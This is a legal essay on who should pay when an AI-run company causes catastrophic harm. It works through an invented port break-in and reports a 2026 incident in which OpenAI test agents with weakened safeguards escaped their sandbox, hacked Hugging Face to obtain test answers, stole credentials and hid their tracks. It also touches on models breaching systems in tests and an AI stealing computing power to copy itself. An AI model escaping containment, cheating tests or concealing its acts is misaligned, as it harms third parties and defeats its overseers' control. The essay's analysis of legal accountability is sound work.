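Courts and legislatures also protect investors by ignoring the boundaries between companies in a group. *The New Corporate Law of Corporate Groups* (Pargendler, 2024) compares how seven large economies do this. A parent's shareholders own no shares in its subsidiaries, so if the law treated each company as strictly separate, they would have no right to inspect a subsidiary's records, sue its directors or vote on the sale of its main assets. Many countries now give them such rights without requiring proof of abuse. For example, the US state of Delaware changed its law in 2003, after the energy company Enron collapsed, to let a parent's shareholders inspect a subsidiary's books.

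Pargendler found little direct correlation between how readily a country disregards the legal separation between companies and their shareholders to benefit shareholders and how readily it does so to benefit creditors. The United Kingdom leads in extending shareholders' rights to subsidiaries but is reluctant to make shareholders pay a company's debts. Brazil has greatly weakened limited liability in corporate groups but has been slower to extend those rights.

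She offers an economic reason for treating the two groups differently. A lender can check one company's assets more cheaply than a whole corporate group's, so keeping the companies separate may make borrowing cheaper. A parent's shareholders have a stake in every subsidiary, so separation only makes it harder for them to monitor the companies. This reasoning does not justify enforcing the separation against the port, which was never a lender. Her comparison also weakens the argument that company boundaries should be ignored only in exceptional cases, since company law routinely ignores them for investors.

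### Shipowners: a cap that knowledge can break

An American statute of 1851 lets a shipowner limit its liability for an accident to the value of the ship afterwards plus the money earned on the voyage. Ordinary companies do not get this protection, and a shipowner loses it if the fault was within its "privity or knowledge". Once someone proves negligence or an unseaworthy ship, the owner has to prove that it did not know of the problem and was not party to it.

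Capping an owner's liability at the ship's value after the accident can leave almost nothing for the victims. When the *Titanic* sank in 1912, all that counted was some lifeboats and the money from fares and freight, together worth about $92,000, against claims of some $16 million. The US Supreme Court allowed the British owner to use the American limit in 1914, and the owner later settled for $664,000. Congress has since required a larger fund for deaths and injuries on many seagoing ships. After a fire on the dive boat *Conception* killed 34 people in 2019, its owners tried to limit their liability to the value of the wreck, which was zero. Congress removed many small passenger boats from the scheme in 2022.

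A company can know something only through people, so judges have had to decide whose knowledge counts. In *Coryell v. Phipps* (1943), the US Supreme Court counted the knowledge of managers responsible for the part of the business where the loss arose. After a fire on the liner *Morro Castle* in 1934, Congress set a broader rule for deaths and injuries on seagoing ships, under which whatever the captain knew before the voyage began counts as the owner's knowledge.

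English judges applied a similar test, "actual fault or privity", to the brewer Guinness, which owned the *Lady Gwendolen*, a ship that carried its stout. In 1961 the ship's captain, who often sailed fast through fog, hit and sank an anchored ship in the Mersey. The Court of Appeal refused to let Guinness limit its liability, because its managers should have noticed the captain's habit and stopped it. Guinness's inattention therefore counted against it, whereas in the ordinary negligence cases staying away could help an owner argue that it owed no duty.

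Many maritime countries, including the United Kingdom, have since adopted a 1976 convention that sets the cap by the size of the ship. To recover more than the cap, a claimant must prove that the owner personally intended the loss, or acted recklessly and knew that such a loss would probably result. Owners accepted a higher cap in exchange for one that is very hard to exceed, which makes the risk easier to insure.

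The *Coryell* test would not work well for an AI-run company. If no human manager knew about the plan to break into the port, the owner could claim that nobody relevant knew. A drafter could follow the rule adopted after the *Morro Castle* fire and treat the AI's knowledge as the owner's, but this would remove the cap in almost every case of deliberate wrongdoing by an AI, because the AI knows what it has planned. Asking what a reasonably attentive owner would have found out, as in the *Lady Gwendolen*, would preserve the cap for owners who had really checked.

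### The Roman fund

Under Roman law a slave could not own property or be sued, but many slaves ran businesses. A master could entrust a slave with a fund (a *peculium*) to trade with. The slave's creditors could sue the master, who normally owed no more than the value of the fund plus any benefit he had received from the deal. The master could first deduct what the slave owed him. If he knew the slave was trading with the fund, he lost this priority and had to share the fund proportionally with the other creditors. A master who had authorised the deal, or had appointed the slave to manage a shop or a ship, owed the whole debt.

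Ugo Pagallo, a legal philosopher, revived the idea in *The Laws of Robots* (2013). His "digital peculium" would be a fund attached to a robot or software agent. People who made contracts with the agent could claim against the fund, and the agent's owner would not risk everything on its decisions. Anyone considering a contract could check the size of the fund first and refuse if it was too small.

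The port had no such choice, and the Romans did not apply the fund rule to this kind of harm. If a slave damaged someone's property, the master had to pay the damages or hand the slave over to the victim. A master who knew what the slave was doing and could have stopped it had to pay in full. Handing over the AI would be worth little to the port, because the developer could license the same model to anyone. The rule for masters who knew and could have intervened is the more useful Roman precedent for a catastrophic tort.

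### Three rules a drafter can copy

Presumed control is the simplest rule to copy. A statute could provide that anyone who owns all or almost all of an AI-run company is jointly and severally liable for its catastrophic torts, unless the owner proves it had no power to set limits on the AI or replace it. In the invented case, this rule would let the port recover $620 million, or 31% of its loss, from the owner and the company together. An owner could sell a small stake to a friend to stay below the ownership threshold, so the rule should also cover anyone who controls the votes, as in the Goldman Sachs case.

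A cap would make the owner's risk easier to predict and insure, but its size must not depend on what survives the disaster. If the cap were the value of the freight company, the port would still recover only $20 million, or 1%. If the statute instead set the cap at $500 million, payable by the owner on top of the company's own assets, the port would recover $520 million, or 26%, and the owner would keep $100 million.

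A knowledge test could then decide which owners keep the cap. Under a test like the one in the *Lady Gwendolen*, the freight company's owner would lose the cap because it set no limits on the AI, and the port would again collect $620 million. An owner that had set sensible limits and checked the AI's plans would owe no more than $500 million. The owner should have to prove what it checked, because it holds the records.

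A rule based on share ownership would not make the developer liable, because it owns no part of the freight company. Wording like Brazil's "directly or indirectly responsible" might, but judges would have to decide how far down the supply chain responsibility goes.

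## Choosing which people and firms must answer

The freight company in the invented case has a single owner, who can replace the AI at will. Few companies are that simple. Some people invest without monitoring the business, others direct it without owning a share, and a separate firm has usually trained the AI. A drafter has to decide which of these people and firms count as principals. The choice affects how much the port collects and who has a reason to prevent the break-in.

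### The five candidates

Shareholders take the profits and decide how much money the company holds. Hansmann and Kraakman pointed out in *Toward Unlimited Shareholder Liability for Corporate Torts* (1991) that limited liability lets owners decide on their own how much of their property a tort victim can reach.

Controllers have the power to direct the company, so they can do more to prevent harm than most shareholders. They can choose the AI, change its instructions or close the business. Making only controllers pay also spares small investors, who can do none of this.

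The deployer picks the AI's task and decides which tools and passwords it gets, so it is a sensible defendant when an established business uses an AI. In the invented case, though, the deployer is the freight company itself, so a rule that covered only deployers would limit the port's recovery to $20 million.

The argument for holding the developer liable is that it can test a model for a tendency to break into computers before anyone uses it, can correct a fault in every copy it still runs, and has $50 billion to pay damages with. But a developer may have thousands of customers and see little of what each one does. If it had to pay for all their disasters, it would raise its prices to cover the cost, and unless it could tell careful customers from careless ones, the careful ones would help pay for disasters the careless ones caused.

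Directors are the last candidates. Delaware requires a corporation's directors to be human, so even an AI-run corporation there would have a person to sue. A director who could lose their house might well refuse a dangerous plan. Hansmann and Kraakman thought uninsured directors would more likely overspend on safety or resign. In an AI-run company, the people who stay may be figureheads, paid to sign whatever the AI decides. If the freight company's director had $200,000, the port could recover only 0.01% of its loss by suing that director.

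That leaves shareholders and controllers as the main candidates for paying the company's own debts, and scholars disagree about which to choose, if either.

### Splitting the debt by shareholding

*Limited Liability and the Corporation* (Easterbrook and Fischel 1985) gives the standard defence of limited liability. Because investors risk only what they put in, they can spread their savings over many companies without studying each one. If every shareholder owed the whole of a company's debts, an investor with small stakes in a hundred companies could be ruined by the debts of any one of them. Investors would also have to monitor their fellow shareholders' wealth, since the richest would end up paying.

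Hansmann and Kraakman accepted this objection to joint and several liability among shareholders, but thought a pro rata form of unlimited liability would avoid it. Under their rule, a shareholder who owns 10% of the shares owes 10% of the company's unpaid tort debt, and doesn't have to pay more because another shareholder is poor. Limited liability would continue for contract debts, since lenders can protect themselves.

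Suppose the freight company's owner had sold 40% of the shares to a pension fund with billions of dollars, and still had $600 million. The court held the company liable for $1.2 billion of the damage, and the company can pay only $20 million. Of the unpaid $1,180 million, the owner would owe $708 million and the fund $472 million. The owner also owes $300 million for its own carelessness, which would bring its total debt to $1,008 million. The port could collect only $600 million from the owner, but it could collect the fund's part in full.

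Investors have faced similar rules before. From 1849 until 1931, California made shareholders liable in proportion to their holdings, for contract debts as well as torts, and its industry still grew. England went further and imposed joint and several liability on the shareholders of its joint stock companies until 1855. By 1844 it had almost 1,000 such companies, some with thousands of shareholders. Hansmann and Kraakman conceded that few tort claims reached shareholders then. The history suggests that people will still buy shares under unlimited liability, but it is little evidence of whether they will take more care.

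The pro rata rule has a serious weakness for AI-run companies, because a rich controller could shed 40% of the debt by putting 40% of the shares in an empty shell company, while still making every important choice. Hansmann and Kraakman also worried that owners would sell risky businesses to "high rollers", people with few other assets who were willing to gamble. They expected such buyers to be scarce, because few people have the skills to run an oil tanker or a drug factory. The buyer of an AI-run company doesn't need the skills to run it, which removes much of that obstacle.

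### Making the controller pay everything

LoPucki (2026), in *Against Limited Liability*, calls limited liability for torts "one of mankind's dumbest mistakes". A company can run a dangerous business through a subsidiary with little capital, take out the profits as dividends, and avoid liability if something goes wrong. No general American law requires a company to hold a minimum amount of capital or carry insurance. He therefore considers tort liability optional for owners, and lists AI among the technologies that will make this more damaging. He cites an estimate that owners shifted $4.3 trillion of risk and loss to others in 2017, about a fifth of American GDP. That figure covers the whole economy, so it can't be used to estimate the size of AI disasters.

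LoPucki's remedy is a federal statute that would make a company's controllers liable for its torts without limit. He prefers this to the pro rata rule partly because collecting from every shareholder of a large company might take hundreds of thousands of lawsuits, while a claim against the controller would usually take one. Shareholders without control would keep limited liability, an idea he takes from a 2002 proposal by another law professor, Nina Mendelson.

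The table applies the three rules to the version of the invented case in which the controlling owner owns 60% of the shares and the pension fund owns 40%. It leaves out the developer and the hosting firm.

| Rule for the company's debt | Company pays | Controlling owner pays | Pension fund pays | Port collects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limited liability | $20 million | $300 million | Nothing | $320 million (16%) |
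| Pro rata liability | $20 million | $600 million | $472 million | $1,092 million (55%) |
| Controller liability | $20 million | $600 million | Nothing | $620 million (31%) |

The pro rata rule does best here only because the fund is rich and the controller is not. If the controller had $5 billion and an empty shell held the other 40%, the port would collect $1.028 billion under the pro rata rule and $1.5 billion under controller liability. The people who set up a company can choose between these ownership structures, and those who expect trouble will choose the one with the shell.

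Mendelson would have held shareholders liable if they had the capacity to control the company. LoPucki would require actual control, and would extend liability to people who control a company without owning its shares. His version is fairer to a large investor that could have interfered and did not. But the difference is unusually important for AI, because the owner of an AI-run company may make no decisions after choosing the AI. The owner would argue that it had only the capacity to control the company, and a judge would have to decide whether choosing the AI was itself an act of control. Mendelson's test suits AI-run companies better, because the owner gains nothing by staying out of the company's decisions.

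LoPucki's statute would make whoever controlled the company at the time of the wrongful act pay, even if someone else controls it when the damage occurs. This would stop an owner from escaping liability by selling the company to someone who can't pay just before payment is due. But with an AI, the wrongful act could be a break-in the AI commits or the decision months earlier to let it run without limits. The statute should say that either one counts. Otherwise an owner could set up a reckless AI, sell the company the next day, and leave the buyer with the liability.

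### The A-corp

In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) would keep limited liability, at least at first. They are more worried that nobody will be able to tell which AI caused a harm, because an AI can copy itself, hire other firms' models for part of a job and delete the copies afterwards. They propose the "algorithmic corporation", or A-corp, a company run by AIs and owned by identified humans.

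A public registry would list each A-corp with a unique number and its owners' names. A sale of the A-corp would take effect only once the registry recorded it. The registry would also hold the A-corp's public key, a code that anyone can use to check its digital signatures. The managing AI would hold the matching private key, which produces the signatures. The AI could spend the A-corp's money, sign its contracts and settle its lawsuits.

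The managing AI could also issue tokens that give other AIs narrower powers. One token might let a helper read the freight company's bookings, and another might let a second helper spend up to $100. A bank or supplier would check the token against the registry in a fraction of a second and refuse anything beyond its limits. Each signed act would leave a record, so an investigator could trace it from the helper to the managing AI, then to the company and its owners. Whatever an AI did under the A-corp's identity would count as the A-corp's own act, so the company could not blame a helper for exceeding its authority. That would help with the problem of how a company without employees can commit a tort.

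The scheme works better for contracts than for attacks. A supplier can refuse an unsigned order, but an AI attacking a port has no reason to identify itself with a signature. Investigators might still trace the attack to the company if its key had authorised payment for the servers used. Arbel and colleagues recognise that deceptive AIs, and customers willing to deal with them, would avoid a voluntary system. They propose eventually requiring AIs to act in public only through A-corps, and penalising businesses that fail to check.

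Arbel and colleagues give two reasons for limiting owners' liability. First, veil piercing and claims for an owner's own negligence already reach many owners who could have prevented the harm, and owners would also lose whatever they had invested. Where no owner could practicably have prevented the harm, Arbel and colleagues think making one pay would deter nothing and might be unfair. Second, limited liability would attract people to the registry, much as it encourages people to form ordinary companies.

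They would revise this position if experience shows that owners should pay more, and would accept wider veil piercing, stronger vicarious liability and even unlimited liability. A legislature could therefore adopt the registry without the limit on liability, by requiring every AI-run company to register its owners and making those owners pay for its catastrophic torts. This would remove the incentive to register voluntarily that limited liability was meant to provide, but that matters little once registration is compulsory.

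In *Agents, Inc*, Werbach (2026) favours a voluntary scheme with three levels, which he calls registration of agents. Basic registration would give an AI agent an identifying number. Standard registration would give it a defined legal status and some legal protection, with limited liability as the reward and veil piercing as the penalty for abuse. At the top level, someone would have to post a surety bond, a guarantee that money will be available for claims, and agree in advance how to settle disputes. He expects the records to help insurers price the risk, so the system could sustain itself without government compulsion. This may work among businesses that choose their trading partners, but the port did not choose the freight company. An owner planning to take large risks with other people's property would probably stay at the lowest level or not register.

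Other scholars see no need for a new kind of legal person. Arbel and colleagues quote Jack Balkin, who wrote in 2015 that the key question is how to divide rights and duties "among human beings" when robots cause injuries. This view, like the state laws that deny AI legal personhood, does not settle whether the owners of an AI-run company should pay.

Rhee (2026) argues in *Do AIs Dream of Electric Duties?* that no autonomous system should run a firm unless the law can hold it to a manager's duties. Even if that became possible, he argues, owners would still need to monitor the AI closely, and their potential liability to outsiders would be one incentive to do so.

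### Can liability deter an owner who cannot control the AI?

Arbel and colleagues imagine a user in 2030 who accepts an AI's offer to speed up a home internet connection. The AI enlists dozens of other AIs, and three months later the FBI arrives because the AIs have been using a defence contractor's network without permission. The user did not know this and had no practical way to watch every step. Threatening such users with ruin would probably not make them watch more closely.

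But an owner that cannot control a risk can still choose not to run the AI, or to run it on fewer jobs. Suppose that the freight business earns its owner $5 million a year, that each year carries a 1% chance of the $2 billion break-in, and that no precaution would reduce that chance. Under limited liability, an owner who is not at fault risks only the company's $20 million, an average cost of $200,000 a year, so it keeps the business open. If the owner had to pay the company's debts, it would risk $620 million, an average of $6.2 million a year, and would do better to close the business. Closing would also be better for everyone else, because the business causes an average of $20 million of damage a year to earn $5 million.

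Hansmann and Kraakman argued that limited liability draws too much money into dangerous industries, even when each ordinary company in them is as careful as it can be. Arbel and colleagues are right that liability cannot produce precautions that do not exist, but their test of deterrence is too narrow, because making owners liable can also reduce how much they invest in dangerous industries.

The calculation also has limits. If the business earned $10 million a year, the owner would keep it open despite unlimited liability, because an owner can't lose more money than it has. An owner who had never considered that the AI might break into a computer wouldn't do the calculation. And a person who could lose a lifetime's savings might abandon a business well worth running, particularly if nobody would insure it. These objections are weaker when the owner is a large company, which can absorb losses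 more easily and has staff to study the risk.

Arbel and colleagues also want the law to deter the AI directly. They compare the AI to a Walmart shop assistant who plans a murder. Walmart may have no way of knowing about the plan, but the assistant knows and can choose not to carry it out. Similarly, an AI that needs money and computing power to achieve its goals should avoid acts that would cost its company money. They claim only that the AI acts as if it had goals and takes account of what would frustrate them, not that it feels fear.

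This is plausible for small harms. It fails for a catastrophic tort, because the company's small assets weaken the AI's incentive to avoid one, just as they would a human manager's. A shop assistant who commits murder faces prison as well as damages, but the A-corp can only lose its assets and be dissolved. If the gain from a break-in is large enough, its AI may accept that risk.

### What happened when owners' liability changed

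Good evidence is scarce. According to an encyclopedia entry on FindLaw, a country tends to have one liability system for everyone, so economists have little to compare. The Supreme Court's 1998 *Bestfoods* decision did allow a comparison. Federal appeals courts had disagreed about when a parent company must pay to clean up its subsidiary's pollution, so the ruling gave some parents more protection than before and changed less for others.

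Pat Akey and Ian Appel used this difference in *The Limits of Limited Liability* (2021). They compared how toxic emissions from subsidiaries' plants changed after the ruling, depending on whether the parent had gained protection. Stronger protection for the parent raised emissions by 5% to 9%. The increase seemed to come from less investment in equipment that reduces pollution rather than from higher production.

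This is the best evidence that owners respond to liability for a subsidiary's harm, and it supports making them pay when they control the safety budget. An owner deciding whether to pay for testing or monitoring an AI faces much the same choice as a parent company deciding whether to buy a filter. The result applies less well to an AI's unexpected acts, because factory emissions are routine and measurable, and the parent knows which equipment would reduce them. No one can convert a 5% to 9% change in yearly emissions into a change in the chance of a $2 billion break-in, either.

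Al Ringleb and Steven Wiggins studied a different response in *Liability and Large-Scale, Long-Term Hazards* (1990). They compared growth in the number of small firms across American industries between 1967 and 1980, when liability for slow-acting hazards was increasing. After allowing for general trends, they found that the number grew faster in the more hazardous industries. They estimated that efforts to avoid liability had increased the number of small corporations in the country by about 20%.

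They concluded that tort liability might be a poor way to control such hazards. Hansmann and Kraakman concluded instead that the law should reconsider limited liability. The study doesn't show which conclusion is right, because it did not report how many of the small firms were subsidiaries of larger ones. Owner liability would make a rich parent pay if it had moved its dangerous work into a subsidiary, but it would do little about an independent firm whose owner was also poor. The same uncertainty applies to AI-run companies, and owners may be more tempted to create small ones, since an AI could manage a hundred companies without hiring a hundred managers.

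The American hazardous waste industry provides some support for making owners liable. In the 1970s it consisted largely of small firms with little capital. In 1976 Congress required waste firms to hold assets or insurance, and in 1980 it passed the clean-up statute that courts later applied to some parent companies, lenders and customers. Hansmann and Kraakman reported that the industry then moved towards fewer, larger and better-funded firms. Because the two laws were passed within four years of each other, nobody can say how much of the shift came from owner liability. Another scholar thought that the wider liability had made firms smaller. Waste companies also kept using subsidiaries in the hope of protecting the parent company.

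### Companies that no human controls

Controller liability does not help the port if the freight company has no controller. In 2014 the law professor Shawn Bayern described how someone could arrange this with an American limited liability company, or LLC. The founder signs an agreement that commits the company to do whatever an algorithm decides, and then resigns as the company's only member. The algorithm can then use the company to own property, make contracts and set up further companies in the same way. Some state laws dissolve an LLC that has had no members for a set period, so the arrangement might not last everywhere.

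LoPucki (2018), in *Algorithmic Entities*, warned that AI-run companies would do best in crime, because an algorithm cannot be arrested and does not fear punishment. He doubted that any single government could stop them, because most countries' laws let an algorithm control most kinds of company, and a company can move abroad if its own country changes the law. Governments also compete to attract companies, which discourages them from imposing strict rules. Arbel and colleagues reply that even an elusive company needs customers and computing power, and that a large country could refuse it access to both unless it registered a human owner.

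If a company still ends up without a controller, the drafter has to find someone else to pay. The fairest choice is the last human who controlled it, because that person decided to release the AI without supervision. They should remain liable until another identified principal with enough money takes over. Verstein, a law professor at UCLA, has suggested a more radical rule for all companies, under which the state that created a company would bear the costs of its limited liability. Delaware would probably ask more questions before registering an AI-run company if it might have to pay for the damage. But its taxpayers would be insuring a business they had no part in, and a foreign tax haven could refuse to pay.

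### Hidden owners and passive investors

Many controllers are hard to find. To form an LLC in Delaware, a founder has to file its office address and the name and address of an agent who can receive legal papers, but not the names of the owners. Federal rules were meant to make companies report who owns them, but since March 2025 they have exempted companies created in the United States.

A registry would help only if owners had good reason not to use false names. One option is to deny limited liability to anyone who owns shares in an unregistered AI-run company, but that threatens only owners who are eventually identified. Arbel and colleagues suggest joint liability for businesses that deal with an AI without checking its registration. In the invented case, a hosting firm that rented servers to an unregistered freight company could then owe more than its $200 million share. The hosting firm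 has only $80 million, so the port would gain little, but the firm would have a strong reason to ask who owned the freight company before switching on the servers.

Foreign owners raise a similar difficulty, because their own courts may refuse to enforce an American judgment against them. LoPucki would require controllers to accept the authority of American courts as a condition of doing business in the country, and bar those who left judgments unpaid. That threat should work on a shipping group that needs American ports, but not on someone who planned to use the company only once.

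Passive investors are easier to find, but it is harder to argue that they are to blame. The pension fund that owned 40% of the freight company had no say over the AI, and if every such investor faced unlimited liability, useful companies might struggle to raise money. Controller liability protects the fund, but it would also protect a hundred friends who each took 1% and agreed to leave everything to the AI. None of them would be a controller, so the port could recover only the company's $20 million and whatever the developer and hosting firm owed.

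A fallback rule could deal with this by making the shareholders of an AI-run company that nobody controls liable for its unpaid catastrophic tort damages, in proportion to their shares. Each of the hundred friends would owe $11.8 million. They could avoid this liability by appointing one of themselves as controller, if that person had enough money or insurance to pay. The rule would probably be too expensive to enforce against the shareholders of a large listed company, but those companies usually have human managers and far more than $20 million.

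### Developers and hosting firms as controllers

Defining a controller by capacity solves the problem of the absent owner, but it may also cover the company's suppliers. The developer may be able to change the model remotely, and the hosting firm can turn off the servers. If these powers make them controllers, both firms will owe the freight company's debts, and the port will naturally sue the developer first.

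The definition of a controller should therefore depend on who has the power to set the company's aims and the limits within which its AI works. The sole owner has that power. A lender has it if the loan agreement lets it rewrite the AI's instructions, but not if it can only demand its money back. An ordinary developer can make a model safer or withdraw it, but does not decide whether the freight company should value speed above obeying the law. A developer that supplies a complete freight business, chooses the AI's instructions and takes most of the profit is a controller, whatever the contract calls it.

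This would leave most developers outside the group that must pay the company's debts. The port would have to sue them for their own part in the disaster, as it would any firm that had supplied a dangerous product.

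## What the victim must prove

Owning or training an AI does not by itself make anyone liable for what it does. The port also needs a legal ground for suing each defendant, and each ground requires different proof. In negligence, the port must show that the defendant was careless. Under vicarious liability, it would have to show that the AI committed a wrong while working for the defendant. Under strict liability, it only has to show that the defendant's AI did the damage. *Anthropic Flags AI Agent Liability Risks as OpenAI Faces Hacking Lawsuit* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has warned that liability for autonomous AI remains an open legal question. The best test so far is the break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026.

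### What happened at Hugging Face

OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, and had reduced the safeguards that normally stop them from attacking other people's computers. The models, which included GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased one, were supposed to stay inside an isolated environment. According to Weil, in *Who should be responsible for OpenAI’s hack of Hugging Face?*, they escaped through a previously unknown software flaw, reached a machine with internet access, and broke into Hugging Face's servers to find the answers to the test.

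About 700 agents took part over roughly two and a half days, according to a later complaint by California. A private lawsuit alleges that they stole passwords and uploaded malicious files, as The Pulse of NH's *OpenAI sued by safety group over autonomous hack of Hugging Face* reports. They also tried to hide what they had done. Hugging Face said the agents had reached a limited set of internal data and some login credentials. The company also faced a potentially expensive clean-up.

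OpenAI could point out that it had written rules forbidding such conduct, trained the models to follow them, and tightly restricted the test environment's network access. A claimant could point out that OpenAI had deliberately weakened a safeguard, and that it named its models as the attackers only after Hugging Face had announced the intrusion.

Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, points out that the usual practical obstacles to suing were missing. OpenAI had identified itself, described its decision to weaken the safeguards in a blog post, and could afford to pay. But Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, said on 31 July that the company would not take legal action "at this time", according to The Straits Times' *When rogue AI launches a cyberattack, who is legally responsible?*. He had said that Hugging Face lacked the time and resources to fight in court, and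 had asked OpenAI for $100 million worth of computing power instead, according to Playtech's *OpenAI este dată în judecată după atacul asupra Hugging Face*. Drafters can't assume that victims with a good case will sue.

### Negligence

American judges often decide whether someone was careless by comparing the cost of a precaution with the harm it would have prevented. Judge Learned Hand expressed this as a formula in *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), a case about a barge that broke loose. If a precaution costs *B* and would prevent a loss *L* that otherwise has probability *P*, failing to take it is careless when *B* < *P* × *L*.

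Suppose the developer in the invented case could have made the AI ask a human before entering another firm's network. This precaution would have cost $2 million a year and cut the yearly chance of the $2 billion break-in from 1% to 0.2%, preventing an average of $16 million of damage a year (0.8% of $2 billion). Leaving it out was therefore careless. If it had cost $30 million a year, leaving it out would have been reasonable, and the port would lose a negligence claim based on that omission.

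The port would struggle to find these numbers. Weil notes that even developers cannot verify whether a model is aligned, meaning that it reliably pursues the aims they intended. A claimant therefore has to show what reasonable care required in a field with few settled standards, using evidence that the defendant holds.

Hugging Face could have alleged at least three careless acts. Weil thinks its strongest argument would be that OpenAI should not have relaxed the safeguards, but he doubts that doing so was unreasonable. Testing a less restricted model is useful because a developer needs to know what the model could do if someone removed its safeguards. Hugging Face could also have criticised the isolated environment, although OpenAI would reply that the agents escaped through an unknown flaw.

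Poor supervision looks like a better argument than either of these. A company that turns off a safeguard has more reason to watch the test closely, and watching it costs little compared with training the model. The private lawsuit alleges poor supervision, according to Business Today's *OpenAI faces lawsuit over Hugging Face system breach incident*. California goes further, alleging that OpenAI ignored or missed signs that agents were escaping the test environment before the attack, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. If the state can prove this, OpenAI will find it hard to argue that nobody could have foreseen the break-in.

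Foreseeability will also be easier to prove in later cases. Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, told AFP that OpenAI could point to the lack of precedent but later defendants could not. Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its own models had broken into three organisations' systems during tests. A developer whose agents escape in 2027 would struggle to argue that it could not have foreseen the risk.

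In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, Ramakrishnan defends negligence as the main ground for suing developers, but wants courts to change it in two ways. The first is to widen the duty of care to cover some economic and emotional harm. Negligence law readily covers injury and physical damage but often gives nothing for purely financial loss. Under his proposal, a developer would owe damages for such loss when its carelessness let a model behave much like a human committing a serious wrong. Hugging Face would benefit, since most of its loss seems to have been the cost of investigating and cleaning up. The port probably doesn't need the change, because it has $2 billion of property damage.

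The second change would help the port more. Ramakrishnan would borrow a rule from product liability that lets a jury infer a defect from the way a product failed. If a new car's steering locks on a straight road, for example, the driver may not have to identify the faulty part. Ramakrishnan would similarly let a claimant put the case to a jury without further evidence of carelessness if a model does something closely resembling a crime or an intentional tort, or clearly falls short of the safety people can legitimately expect.

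Courts already draw similar inferences. In the English case *Byrne v Boadle* (1863), a barrel of flour fell from a warehouse window onto a passer-by, and the court held that the accident itself was evidence of negligence. Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, says in Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* that if a self-driving car runs a red light, a court may be able to infer fault without examining the car's data.

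Ramakrishnan's rule lets the port's case reach a jury, but the port could still lose if the developer shows that it tested the model thoroughly and that no reasonable precaution would have stopped the break-in. The developer has the test records, so it makes sense to give it a strong reason to produce them.

The inference is harder to use when several firms shared control of the AI. In *Ybarra v. Spangard* (1944), a patient woke from an appendix operation with an injured shoulder and could not say who had hurt him. California's Supreme Court let him rely on an inference of negligence against all the doctors and nurses who had charge of him, leaving each to explain what they had done. A drafter could apply the same inference to the developer, the owner and the hosting firm. But the hosting firm may have seen only encrypted traffic, and it should escape liability if it proves that it could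 not have prevented the attack.

Ramakrishnan accepts that liability has the serious side effect of discouraging developers from investigating and disclosing risks. For example, OpenAI's public account of the weakened safeguards is useful to other developers, but also to anyone who sues OpenAI. He therefore considers liability inadequate without regulation that empowers government bodies or neutral experts to check developers' work before anything goes wrong.

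### Vicarious liability

If a human employee of OpenAI had broken into Hugging Face to cheat on an internal exercise, OpenAI would have been liable no matter how carefully it had hired and trained that person. Hugging Face would only have had to prove that the employee committed a wrong in the course of the job.

The same claim fails when an AI causes the harm, because an AI owes nobody a duty and so has committed no wrong that a court could attribute to the company. Weil adds that the main federal anti-hacking statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, covers people who "intentionally" access a computer without permission, and that its drafters had humans in mind.

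A legislature could fix this by telling courts to judge an AI's conduct as if a human had done it. Courts would then need to decide which misconduct counts as part of the job. Weil compares an AI to a nightclub bouncer. The club is liable if the bouncer breaks a customer's arm while throwing him out too roughly, but not if the bouncer leaves the door to attack a romantic rival. Likewise, a company would be liable for what its AI did while trying to complete the assigned task, but probably not for what it did in pursuit of an unintended goal it had picked up in training.

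Like the rough bouncer, the Hugging Face agents used unlawful means to get what OpenAI wanted, which was a high score on the test. Likewise, the AI in the invented case broke into the port to speed up shipments, which was its job.

The test produces a worse result when an AI has aims of its own. Suppose the freight company's AI had attacked the port to steal computing power for copies of itself. Under Weil's account of the test, the company would probably not be liable, even though most people would consider this the more alarming failure.

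The English case *WM Morrison Supermarkets v Various Claimants* (2020) helps explain why this exception exists for humans. An auditor at the supermarket published the payroll data of almost 100,000 colleagues. The Supreme Court held that Morrisons was not vicariously liable, because he was pursuing a personal vendetta against it rather than doing his job. An employer does not create its employees' private lives and has little control over them. An AI has no private life, and its unwanted goals come from its training or its instructions. The case for excusing the company is therefore much weaker, so a drafter who adopts vicarious liability should drop the exception.

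It would also be hard to apply. An AI might gather money or passwords because they help with the assigned task, some other goal, or both. The port would have to prove which, perhaps from the AI's own written record of its reasoning.

The statute must also specify whose employee the AI is treated as. In the invented case, the AI worked for the freight company, so ordinary vicarious liability would make that company liable. This would settle how a company with no human staff can commit a tort, but the port could still collect only $20 million from it. For the port to collect more, the statute would have to treat the AI as also working for the owner or the developer.

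### Strict liability

Some activities remain dangerous even when done carefully. Courts have long made people who blast with explosives or keep wild animals pay for the resulting harm, without requiring victims to prove carelessness. If a tiger escapes from a private zoo and mauls a neighbour, the keeper cannot avoid liability by showing that the cage was well built.

Weil argues that developing the most advanced AI models belongs in the same category. OpenAI's precautions were not obviously careless, yet its agents got out and attacked another company. He thinks strict liability is meant to cover the risk that remains after such precautions. He would also require insurance and have courts consider punitive damages for risks too large to insure.

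In the numerical example, a developer that takes the $2 million precaution still leaves a 0.2% yearly chance of the break-in, which causes the port an average of $4 million in losses a year. Under negligence, the developer owes nothing for those losses, so the port bears them. Strict liability shifts them to the developer, which then has a reason to look for safety measures that courts don't yet expect, or to stop selling the model for jobs that aren't worth the danger.

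Calo doubts that courts will go this far without new legislation if they consider AI socially useful. American judges usually ask whether an activity creates a highly significant risk even when everyone takes reasonable care, and whether it is in common use. In *Indiana Harbor Belt v. American Cyanamid* (1990), a tank car leaked a toxic chemical in a Chicago rail yard. Judge Richard Posner refused to impose strict liability on the chemical's manufacturer, because careful maintenance could have prevented the leak and negligence law was adequate for such cases. OpenAI could make a similar argument against strict liability, and evidence that better supervision would have stopped the agents would strengthen that argument.

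Ramakrishnan objects on economic grounds that a developer collects only part of the benefit its models bring to society, so if it had to pay for all the harm, it might hold back models that would do more good than harm. He thinks negligence takes better account of those wider benefits. This argument seems strongest for everyday uses, such as a model that helps doctors write letters, and is weaker for a model that can enter other firms' computers without supervision.

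One compromise would borrow from the law of animals. In many American states, the common law makes a dog's owner strictly liable only if the owner knew the dog was unusually dangerous, although plenty of states have passed stricter statutes. A legislature could make a developer strictly liable once it knows its model has attacked outsiders or tried to escape from tests. But that would give developers another reason not to look for such behaviour, unless the rule also covered behaviour that proper testing would have revealed.

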